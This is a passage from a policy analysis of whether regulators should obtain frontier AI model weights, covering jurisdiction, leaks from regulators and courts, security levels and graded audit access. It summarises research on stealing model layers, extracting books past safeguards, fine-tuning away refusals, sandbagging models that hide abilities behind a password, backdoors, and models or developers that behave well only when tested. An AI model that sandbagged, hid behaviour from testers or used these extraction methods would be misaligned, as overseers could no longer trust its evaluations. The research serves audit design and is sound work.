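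A financial supervisor wants to know whether banks could keep operating if the model failed. It has no direct power over the developer, because the EU has not designated the developer as a critical supplier. Even if the EU did, the supervisor would learn more about this from a recovery exercise than from the weights.

The AI Office asks whether someone who stole the model could retrain it to attack power grids. This is the strongest of the four demands, because the 2026 regulation explicitly mentions weights and ordinary prompts cannot show what a retrained model would do. But the Office's experts could retrain the model in Oregon and delete the altered version afterwards. The AI Act limits officials to what is strictly necessary, so an order for access in Oregon would probably be upheld, but an order to send a copy to Brussels probably would not.

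In the table, "settled" means the text of a law or a court ruling gives the answer, and "judgement" means a competent lawyer could argue the other side.

| Authority | Do the words cover weights? | Does the inquiry need them? | Would something less intrusive do? | Does it have power over the developer? | Does another law forbid delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Probably (judgement) | No (judgement) | Yes, test questions and chat records (judgement) | Yes for a written order, no for a search in Oregon (settled) | Not at present (settled) |
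| Data protection | Probably, whether or not they are personal data (judgement) | Probably, to test the claim of anonymity (judgement) | Yes, supervised tests instead of a copy (judgement) | Yes for a written order, no for a search in Oregon (settled) | Not at present (settled) |
| Financial | Probably, but only after designation (judgement) | No (judgement) | Yes, a recovery exercise (judgement) | No, because the developer is not designated (settled) | Not at present (settled) |
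| EU AI Office | Yes (settled) | Probably, to test retraining (judgement) | Yes, retraining in Oregon instead of a copy (judgement) | Yes, because the model is on the EU market (settled) | Not at present (settled) |

The last column could change in an afternoon, as Anthropic found in June.

The example also assumes that the weights never leave Oregon, but companies often run models in European data centres so that answers arrive faster or customers' data stays in the EU. If this developer put a copy in Dublin, officials could reach it without crossing a border, and delivering it to an Irish authority would no longer mean sending it out of the United States. The demand would still have to be necessary and proportionate. But the developer would have given up its best practical protection for faster answers, and it should involve its lawyers in that decision.

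## How compelled material leaks from the bodies that hold it

If one of those four authorities obtained a copy, the weights would be only as safe as its computers and staff. Nobody has reported an authority holding a frontier model, let alone losing one. The leaks reported so far involve other material that companies gave to regulators and courts, such as vaccine research, unpublished profits and sealed court filings.

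### Thefts from regulators and courts

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the EU, and companies that want approval must send it their research. In late 2020 hackers opened documents about the Covid-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer. According to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), the documents were on an EMA server and the hackers had not breached either company's systems. Reuters (2021) relayed a report in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant that blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies. The newspaper's sources believed the Russians had been inside the EMA's systems for more than a month.

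Some of the documents soon appeared online. EMA first said that the thieves had manipulated some emails in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. After a closer look, it explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that the thieves had combined material from different mailboxes and added their own titles. Someone who stole an AI model's test results could mislead people in a similar way by publishing the twenty most alarming answers without the thousands of harmless ones, and the developer could not honestly call the published answers forgeries.

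Companies file reports with the SEC through its EDGAR system, and they could send a test filing first to check that it would go through. Some put real, unpublished earnings in the test, although the SEC did not need them. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, copied such files and passed them to traders, who used them before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC fixed the weakness that year but did not realise until August 2017 that anyone might have profited from it, and it announced the breach the following month. A developer that has to test a delivery of weights could avoid this risk by sending a file of random numbers instead.

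An intruder used an account with administrator privileges to read other people's mailboxes at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. The OCC learned of this on 11 February 2025 from Microsoft, which hosted the mail, according to the OCC's letter to bank chief executives (2025). The intruder had reached more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails since May 2024, according to WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* (2025). Early press reports put the start in June 2023, so the intrusion lasted either nine months or about twenty.

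The OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails contained "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, acknowledged "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Some large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, responded by restricting what they sent the agency electronically, which made supervision harder. The known breach was not in either of the OCC's separate systems for receiving files from banks, but such systems cannot protect files that officials later attach to emails.

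The breach of the US federal courts' filing system lasted longest. Russian government hackers had access for years and searched specifically for sealed records, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025). They used stolen login details and a flaw in an outdated server. The courts only began adding multifactor authentication, a basic precaution that requires more than a password, in May 2025. A federal judge blamed years of underinvestment.

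Judges in the AI copyright cases rely on sealing to protect the parties' secrets. The weights or a full training dataset would be too large to file, but expert reports describing them can be filed. US Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025) acknowledges that sealed filings can contain proprietary information and attract attackers. Bloomberg's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reported that more than 20 federal courts later stopped anyone from viewing sealed documents electronically. The judiciary also brought forward its replacement case management system by two to three years, according to Bloomberg's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026).

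Courts can also leak confidential material without being hacked. In June 2023 a federal court in San Francisco released Sony documents in which someone had blacked out figures with a marker pen. The figures showed through on the scans, and readers learned that one of Sony's games had cost $220 million to make.

### The European breaches of 2026

The European Commission has the clearest power of any authority to demand weights, and it suffered at least three breaches in 2026. In the first, attackers exploited flaws that Ivanti had only just disclosed in Endpoint Manager Mobile, its program for managing staff phones. According to BeyondMachines' *Dutch Authorities Hit by Ivanti Zero-Day Exploits* (2026), the same attacks affected the Dutch data protection authority, the Dutch Council for the Judiciary and Finland's state IT provider. At the end of February the Dutch government (2026) gave parliament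 a longer list of public bodies where it had found traces of misuse or could not rule it out.

The attackers in the Dutch cases obtained names, work phone numbers, email addresses and device details. This is much less serious than the theft of a case file, but a thief who knows which officials are working on a model, and what phones they carry, can more easily impersonate one of them.

In March attackers stole 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from the Commission's Amazon cloud account. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded that they had got in through Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. Criminals had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through a normal update. The attackers obtained a key to the account on 19 March. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March and shut the attackers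 out the next day. The stolen data related to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, including at least 29 other EU bodies. An extortion group published all of it on 28 March.

These files came from public websites, and the Commission found no sign that the attackers had reached its internal systems. One of the alerts was for unusually heavy network traffic. Kimi K3's weights are about 17 times the size of the stolen archive, so a theft of weights that large might have set off the alert sooner. But a thief with five days could copy them at less than four megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

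The third attack did reach internal systems. The Commission detected it on 22 October, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reported that staff could not use some personnel systems for about ten days. On 19 November Regnier reported no evidence of a breach affecting "Commission staff as a whole". Four days later he confirmed that data about users of EU Academy, the Commission's online training site, had leaked. The data consisted of names and email addresses, according to Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*.

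Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected a China-backed group of carrying out the attack, which was still under way. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), summarising that report, adds that the suspicion is based on the attack's sophistication and on the use of ARTEX, a Chinese-built tool for finding vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence, since anyone can use ARTEX.

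On 24 August, the AI Office had sent developers questions about how they protect their models, so some of the answers were probably on the Commission's computers when the attack began. Nobody has reported that the attackers reached the answers, but a developer still drafting its reply has good reason to ask where the Commission will keep it.

### Insiders

In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris's job at the Nevada Gaming Control Board was to look for flaws in the software of gambling machines, which gave him access to their source code. He used that access to alter slot machines so that they paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. He reportedly did this by modifying the Board's testing equipment so that it installed the altered code during inspections.

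Harris then studied the program that chose the winning numbers in keno, a game like a lottery, and worked out how to predict them. In January 1995 his accomplice won $100,000 at a casino in Atlantic City. The casino grew suspicious and called investigators, who traced the scheme back to Harris. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison, and he served about two.

The Board had to let somebody read the code to check that the games were fair. Its mistake was to give one person the code, the testing tools and access to working machines, with nobody checking that person's work. An evaluator who can both examine and alter a frontier model would be in a similar position. They could steal the weights, or find an undisclosed way around the safeguards, leave it out of the report and sell it.

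Staff may also take files to help them find their next job. In December 2018 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Allison Aytes, a former official at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, of stealing confidential documents. The documents came from "living wills", plans that large banks must give regulators to show how the banks could be wound up in a crisis. Prosecutors argued that she wanted the documents to help her get a job at a bank.

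The two best-known leaks of model weights also came from authorised recipients. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta's application process evidently did not screen out the leaker. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither model was at the frontier, and neither company guarded the weights as closely as it would a secret.

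### When a hostile state is the inspector

Russia has long required Western companies to let it examine the source code of security products before it approves them for certain uses. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Russian authorities had carried out such reviews for 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and for 28 in the following three years. Cisco, IBM and SAP were among the companies that agreed. The officials wanted to check for backdoors that would let American spies in, a reasonable worry after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. But one of the agencies involved was the FSB, a Russian security service, and American prosecutors had charged FSB officers with hacking Yahoo.

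ArcSight, a product that warns security staff of possible attacks on their network, caused the most alarm. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sold it to the Pentagon. Reuters reported in October 2017 that HPE had also let a Russian company, Echelon, review ArcSight's source code on behalf of a Russian defence agency. HPE said that the review took place under supervision at a centre outside Russia, that no code left the premises, and that the reviewers found no backdoors.

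These precautions, much the same as those a developer would propose for its weights, prevented Echelon from keeping a copy but did not stop its staff from learning how ArcSight worked. Echelon's president told Reuters that the company had to report any vulnerability it found to the Russian government, though it would tell the developer first. Former American officials feared that Russia could use such knowledge to blind the Pentagon's defences. Reuters found no attack that resulted from the review.

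Some companies stopped allowing reviews. The antivirus maker Symantec did so because it did not think the Russian laboratory was independent enough of the government. In 2018 Congress required companies that sell certain technology to the Pentagon to disclose whether they have let foreign governments review the code. The Pentagon did not propose detailed disclosure rules until November 2024. Buyers can learn from a disclosure that a foreign state may know a product's weaknesses, but disclosure cannot undo the review.

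Since September 2021, China has required suppliers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, so the government can learn of flaws without looking at code. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shared these reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that also runs hacking operations. If a similar rule made a frontier AI developer report every method of bypassing its safeguards, the developer would be giving those methods to the people most likely to use them.

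### Lawful exits

Material can also leave an authority legally, because freedom of information laws let the public request government documents. American federal law exempts trade secrets, and the EU's rules protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Officials would almost certainly refuse a request for weights on these grounds. Reports on a model's dangers are harder to withhold, because the public has an obvious interest in them.

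Drug companies tried to stop the EMA from releasing the clinical and safety studies they had submitted for approval. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the agency in two such cases. It held that no general presumption of confidentiality covered these studies, so a company had to explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it. An AI developer should therefore mark the sensitive passages when it submits a test report, and give a reason for each.

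Authorities also share material with one another, as several of the EU laws already described allow. In the United States, the FTC cannot use its confidentiality rules to withhold material from a congressional committee, although it must notify the company. A committee may publish what it receives, as a British parliamentary committee did with the report on the Royal Bank of Scotland. Each transfer may be sensible, but the developer can lose track of who has its material.

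An accused company has a right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may belong to a rival. Suppose the European Commission accuses developer A of breaking the AI Act, and the Commission's file includes detailed test results from developer B's model. Under Article 8 of the Commission's 2026 regulation, A may see redacted versions of documents mentioned in the accusation. A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file unredacted. They form a confidentiality ring, the EU's counterpart to the American "attorneys' eyes only" restriction.

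The ring opens only after the Commission has notified A of its preliminary findings. The ring's members must not work for A, must not pass on what they read, and may use it only in that case and related proceedings. The Commission decides whether they read the documents electronically or at its offices. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document altogether if the likely harm to B outweighs A's need for the document. B should ask the Commission to withhold weights if anyone proposes putting them in the file.

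Few people understand frontier models well enough to serve as technical experts, and developers are the most likely employers of those who do. The regulation does not forbid a member of the ring from joining A or one of its competitors. A member who does so during the investigation or within three years afterwards must promptly inform the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. That assurance covers files but not what the member remembers. An expert could easily remember how a rival filtered its training data, though not a trillion weights.

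B could also lose protection through carelessness. The Commission can set a deadline for B to identify its business secrets, and may treat the material as not confidential if B misses it. If the Commission decides to disclose something B has marked as secret, B has one week to object. A company that supplies documents voluntarily is taken to agree that others may see them under Article 8, so a developer should settle the terms before it volunteers anything.

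### RAND's security levels

How well a custodian must protect weights depends on who wants to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND define five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | What such an attack might involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
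| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

AI may make the last column out of date, because an attack that took ten experts several months in 2024 may now take fewer people and less time. A custodian whose defences have not changed may therefore have dropped a level.

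Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to rate their security. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated state attackers, which puts it at roughly level 3. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which most leading developers have signed, sets a goal of protection against non-state attackers and insiders, also about level 3. Anthropic's accidental publication of its code in March 2026 suggests that such a standard is harder to meet every day than on paper. No developer had publicly demonstrated level 4 or 5 by early December 2026, and RAND's researchers thought in 2024 that level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

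Regulators and courts do not publish ratings either, but their breaches give some indication of their security. A filing system without multifactor authentication would probably not meet even level 2. The group that published the Commission's web data in March was criminal, so that part of the Commission's cloud did not withstand attackers whom level 3 should stop. Web hosting is not a fair measure of the whole Commission's security, and an authority might keep weights on a far more secure system than its email. But the authority would have to show this, because the AI Act does not require it to meet any particular level.

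Some government facilities are built to resist foreign spies, including the American nuclear weapons laboratories that might be used under S. 2938. These are probably safer than most developers' data centres, but not perfectly safe. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Like model weights, the tools were files that anyone could use once they had leaked. North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017.

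### What each extra copy adds

The two-custodian sum near the start of this subject grows quickly when more authorities hold copies. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and five authorities each have a 3 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the six loses the weights is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97^5) = 1 − 0.842 = 0.158, or about 16 per cent

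Each of the six authorities is only slightly less secure than the developer, but the total risk is almost eight times the developer's own. If all six keep their copies for three years, the total risk rises to about 40 per cent.

This total is correct only if breaches are independent, but organisations that use the same software tend to be breached together, as the Ivanti attacks showed. If either all five authorities or none of them lost the weights in a given year, the total risk would fall to 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 5 per cent. For a given risk at each authority, shared weaknesses make the total risk smaller, because five thefts of the same file are not much worse than one.

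The other effect is that attackers choose their targets. An authority's past record reflects the files it held then, and a frontier model would attract attackers who had ignored it before. If this doubled each authority's risk to 6 per cent, the total risk would be about 28 per cent. A thief who broke into one authority might also find passwords or correspondence that helped them break into the next. The extra attention probably matters more than the shared software for frontier weights, because a state that wants the model can try all six custodians and needs to get into only one.

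### Developers leak too

A regulator could fairly reply that developers have a poor security record themselves. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies.

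These cases are a good reason to inspect how developers protect their weights, but they give authorities little reason to take a copy, since doing so neither removes the developer's copy nor fixes its security weaknesses.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold around 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Regulators did not routinely examine such code, and the cars passed. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the deception without the source code, by measuring exhaust on the road, but by then the cars had been polluting for several years. A developer whose model behaves well only when it detects a test could deceive a regulator in the same way, even unintentionally.

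Inspection can also reduce the risk of theft. Suppose an official visits the developer in the example, finds that administrators can export the weights without a colleague's approval, and gets the developer to require it. If the change halves the developer's yearly risk to 1 per cent and the official takes no copy away, the weights are safer than before anyone demanded access.

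## Choosing the least access that answers the question

An official can inspect a model without taking a copy, by reading its documentation, asking it questions or retraining it. Deeper access usually exposes more of the developer's secrets, so an authority should first identify the question it has to answer, then demand the shallowest access that could answer it.

### Eight levels of access

In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager listed several styles of access to a model, including sampling its answers, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Kembery and colleagues used the same list but warned that the styles overlap, because people can sometimes work out one part of a model from access to another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses older terms from software testing. A black-box tester sees only a system's inputs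 and outputs, while a white-box tester can also examine the weights and internal computations. A regulator can choose among at least eight levels of access, the first of which doesn't involve the model at all.

Documents show how the developer built the model and what its own tests found. They also help an official decide what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group of people wrote some of the training data, Casper and colleagues would look for particular social biases in the model. But documents can't show that the model behaves as its developer describes, and a thief who reads them may learn how to build a rival model. Anthropic has suggested that it would generally seek to share information about a model's architecture (its internal design) with outside evaluators if that information was highly relevant to a risk. It also noted "a high risk of inadvertent leaks", according to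 *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

An official using black-box queries sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer does. Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that every audit needs at least this much access, because the answers show how the system would behave in practice. The answers show this only if the developer gives testers the same system as its customers. Queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, since nobody can try every prompt. An official who gets a refusal also may not know whether it came from the model or from the filters around it.

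A developer can also give testers more information than the answers alone. Language models write one token at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token that could come next. A tester who sees these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is, instead of asking thousands of times until it appears. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In a pilot by the evaluator METR, developers shared the unedited reasoning of internal models. Such reasoning can help a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that declines to, but it leaves out anything the model works out without writing down. Kembery and colleagues warned that releasing it might make powerful models easier to jailbreak, or trick past their safeguards.

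Officials can also test a version without filters or trained refusals, which shows roughly what a thief could do soon after stealing the weights. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) criticised Meta for leaving this out of its safety tests of Llama 3. Meta had measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but anyone could cheaply fine-tune the refusals away. Testing without safeguards still misses abilities that appear only after further training. It also creates a security risk, because anyone who steals a login for this version can ask a frontier model for help with a cyberattack.

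Permission to fine-tune lets officials supply training examples and test the altered model. The training runs on the developer's machines, so the weights stay there. Officials learn which behaviors modest retraining would bring out, but not how the model produces them. The training examples also need protection, because a set that removes one model's refusals may work on others.

With remote white-box access, officials send programs to the developer's servers to examine or change the model's internal numbers, and receive the results but not the weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. An official could prompt a model as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal numbers would be stronger evidence than matching answers that the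 model isn't sycophantic. This access can still leak weights, because someone might be able to reconstruct them from some results, such as weights multiplied by the signals that pass through them. The developer therefore has to check what each program sends back.

On-site white-box access allows the same tests with fewer restrictions on the programs, because someone can check the results before they leave the building. Officials can also see which machines serve the public. Information can still leak, mainly through what visitors remember and what they carry out on their devices.

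A full copy lets the authority run any test for as long as it likes without the developer watching, but it adds no new kind of test. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, copying the weights is the only thing an auditor can do with unrestricted access but not through a good remote interface. They acknowledged that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface was still an open problem. Until someone solves it, the practical alternative to a copy for the most demanding tests is to run them at the developer's premises.

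### What ordinary queries give away

Even customers can sometimes extract part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a mathematically equivalent form of the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of a third, gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $200, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. A model's width is how many numbers it passes to its last layer. That layer turns those few thousand numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which can have 100,000 entries, so the scores contain patterns that reveal the layer.

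The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the researchers checked their method, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 per cent of the total. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* proposes defences that include adding noise to the results and restricting a feature that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. A regulator that asks for detailed probabilities may be asking the developer to undo such a fix, so it should request them only for the tests that need them.

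A rival can also train its own model to imitate another's outputs, which is called distillation. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitating commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 each. These were embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, and a frontier chatbot would be much harder to imitate. A regulator's few thousand test answers wouldn't help a rival much, especially since it can buy more with an ordinary account.

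Querying a model can also reveal text it was trained on. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Their best attempts at the first Harry Potter book recovered 95.8 per cent of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards to extract text from the Claude and GPT models, but not from the other two. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. They warned the four companies 90 days before publishing, and the method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. An authority's test transcripts could therefore contain copyrighted or personal text even if the authority never asked for training data.

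### How much deeper access adds

In January 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models were almost entirely black-box. Casper and colleagues argued that month that auditors who can see inside a model find better attacks, because they can calculate which change to a prompt would bring the model closer to failing. They can also trace a fault to its cause. Google had taken the opposite position while lobbying the EU in 2021, saying there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

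In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much depth of access matters. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it got and how large the auditor was. One task, which used 1,650 small models, was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Google was right about questions like this one, because the difference in treatment shows up in the model's answers.

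Depth of access mattered more for detecting lies. The researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and scored each auditor by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor 1. With 3,000 examples but no access to the model's internals, auditors averaged 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 after only 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But auditors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and for one kind deeper access made them worse. A regulator should therefore be wary of a lie detector shown to work only on the kinds of lies it was trained on.

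More queries can't always replace deeper access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Testers who can only send prompts are unlikely to find it, even with the full training data, because they would have to guess the trigger.

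*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is little consensus on how outside assessments should work. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the discussion more precise:

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, visible reasoning and versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training data and tests, more detail on safeguards, at least 20 working days |
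| AL2 | Adds token probabilities and fine-tuning | Adds detailed test methods and deployment settings |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal computations and custom training methods | Adds a detailed breakdown of the data and full test reports, more than 20 working days |

They link these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and consider AL2 feasible for developers. They based the levels on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts, but did not measure what each level adds. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Outside testers also had little time, with less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluations still took place through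 an API by September, though some evaluators had begun working inside developers' offices.

The levels help people compare audits, but a regulator shouldn't demand all the access a level includes. An official who wants to fine-tune a model may not need its token probabilities, and EU law allows the Commission to request only what is strictly necessary.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level is the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but the researchers did not consider the third or fourth level feasible yet. A regulator can't rule out deception by taking a copy of the model, because a dishonest developer could deliver the wrong one.

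### Four questions regulators ask

None of these common questions normally requires a copy of the weights.

| Question | Start with | Go deeper if |
|---|---|---|
| Does a ranking favour its owner's products? | Test searches and records of real rankings | Price or delivery could explain the result |
| Did a developer train on a particular book or person's data? | A search of the training data on the developer's machines | The search could miss altered text |
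| Do safeguards hide a dangerous ability? | A version without safeguards, then fine-tuning | Test results conflict |
| Is the tested model the one on sale? | The same prompts sent through ordinary accounts | The answers differ, or the developer may recognise the accounts |

For rankings, the number of searches matters more than the depth of access. If officials count how often the owner's product comes first in a random sample of n searches, the margin of error is at most about 1/√n. That is 10 percentage points for 100 searches and one point for 10,000.

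Officials who can't send their own searches can use records of past ones. The usual method is to train a model to imitate the company's system, then analyse the model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can dispute the result, because a different imitation may give a different explanation. The paper's method works directly from the records and finds which facts best predict the system's decisions. It can include facts that the system never received, so officials studying a shopping platform's rankings could add whether the platform's owner sells each product. If ownership predicts a high rank, the reason might still be that the owner's products are cheaper. To find out, officials could have the company rank the same listing twice with only the seller changed. Britain's CMA can already order a company with strategic market status to run such a test.

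To find out whether a developer trained on a particular book, an authority should look in the training data. A long passage from the book in a model's answers is also good evidence, but failure to extract the book proves little. Judges in two American cases, against Anthropic and Meta, noted that authors had no compelling evidence that the companies' models could reproduce their books. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted almost all of two copyrighted books from an Anthropic model. Personal data is even harder to trace from a model's answers, since a fact about someone may have come from many pages or be a guess. The weights would help little with either question.

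Testers may miss a model's dangerous ability even when the model has no safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five versions of an open model. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not deliberately underperform but had odd habits meant to mislead the testers. A second team spent 160 hours studying prompts, transcripts and the models' internal signals, and classified only one of the five correctly. In another 80 hours, when it was allowed to train the models, it got two right.

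Training was much better at restoring the hidden ability than at identifying the models that had underperformed. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both underperforming models to full performance, but it also improved some of the others, so the team still struggled to tell them apart. A regulator usually needs to know what a model can do, and often doesn't need to know whether the ability was hidden, so fine-tuning is the natural next step after testing a version without safeguards. The researchers caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. For a subject such as pathogens, someone would also have to write the correct answer, and the authority would have to guard it.

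Officials can check whether they tested the model that customers use by opening ordinary accounts without identifying themselves and sending the same prompts to both versions. They can then compare many answers, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Token probabilities reveal smaller changes. *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* describes a technique that recovers some of a model's hidden dimensions and can also detect unannounced updates.

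A developer that recognises the testers could still fake the results. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Access to the score behind each prediction and to all the internal layers raised their average performance to roughly 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing, which is still far from reliable. These were small models, so the figure may not hold for a chatbot.

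If officials suspect this, a site visit is more useful than better-designed queries. They can compute a hash of the weights on the public-facing servers and compare it with the hash of the tested file. They should also record the filters, hidden instructions and settings, because changes to any of these can alter the model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same.

### Training data, from summaries to the full set

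A summary of training data lists the kinds of sources the developer used and those it excluded. It may be enough for an official to judge whether the developer considered the risks, but it can't show whether one person's medical history is in the data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose disclosing more in stages, first the proportion of material with dangerous uses and then a full breakdown with controlled searches. They found no frontier developer that had given safety evaluators more than the most basic information. The newspapers suing OpenAI had more access, since they could search the datasets themselves.

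A search tool lets officials find a particular name or book while the data stays with the developer. It misses misspellings and paraphrases, and finds only what they think to look for. Officials can check that it works by searching for documents they already know are there. They should keep their search terms private where possible, because a list of complainants' names is sensitive.

Random samples show how common something is. If officials read 10,000 randomly chosen documents and find no medical records, they can be 95 per cent confident that such records make up less than about 0.03 per cent of the collection. In a collection of ten billion documents, that could still be three million medical records. A sample is also nearly useless for finding a particular document, which this one would have a one-in-a-million chance of including. The developer shouldn't choose the sample, and removing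 personal details from it can distort the result. Zaccour and colleagues note that artificial records designed to resemble real ones may leave out unusual cases, which are more likely to involve minorities.

Some questions require access to the full dataset. Casper and colleagues recount that researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child abuse material that earlier checks had missed. An official looking for problems nobody has described yet needs to run new programs over all of the data. The programs can run where the data is stored, and the official can take away counts and the locations of suspect files.

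### When an authority might need a copy

Secret tests are the most convincing reason to move weights. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon may not be able to put its questions on a company's computers, because the questions would reveal classified information. It could instead move the weights to an isolated government machine for the test and erase them afterwards. Secure enclaves, which hide code and data from a machine's owner, may eventually let the government keep its questions secret and the company keep its weights secret.

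A developer might also go out of business or lose the staff who can run its model. An inspector would then have nobody to work with, and a court might need to place the weights with someone else. If the company is still operating but might delete evidence, an order to preserve the model is safer than a transfer of the weights.

The need to repeat a test months later is a weaker reason to demand the weights, because an authority that expects an appeal can order the developer to keep the tested version, its filters and its settings working until the case ends. The order matters because developers often retire models. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disappeared from Claude's public interface before their 90 days ended.

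## Inspection and custody arrangements

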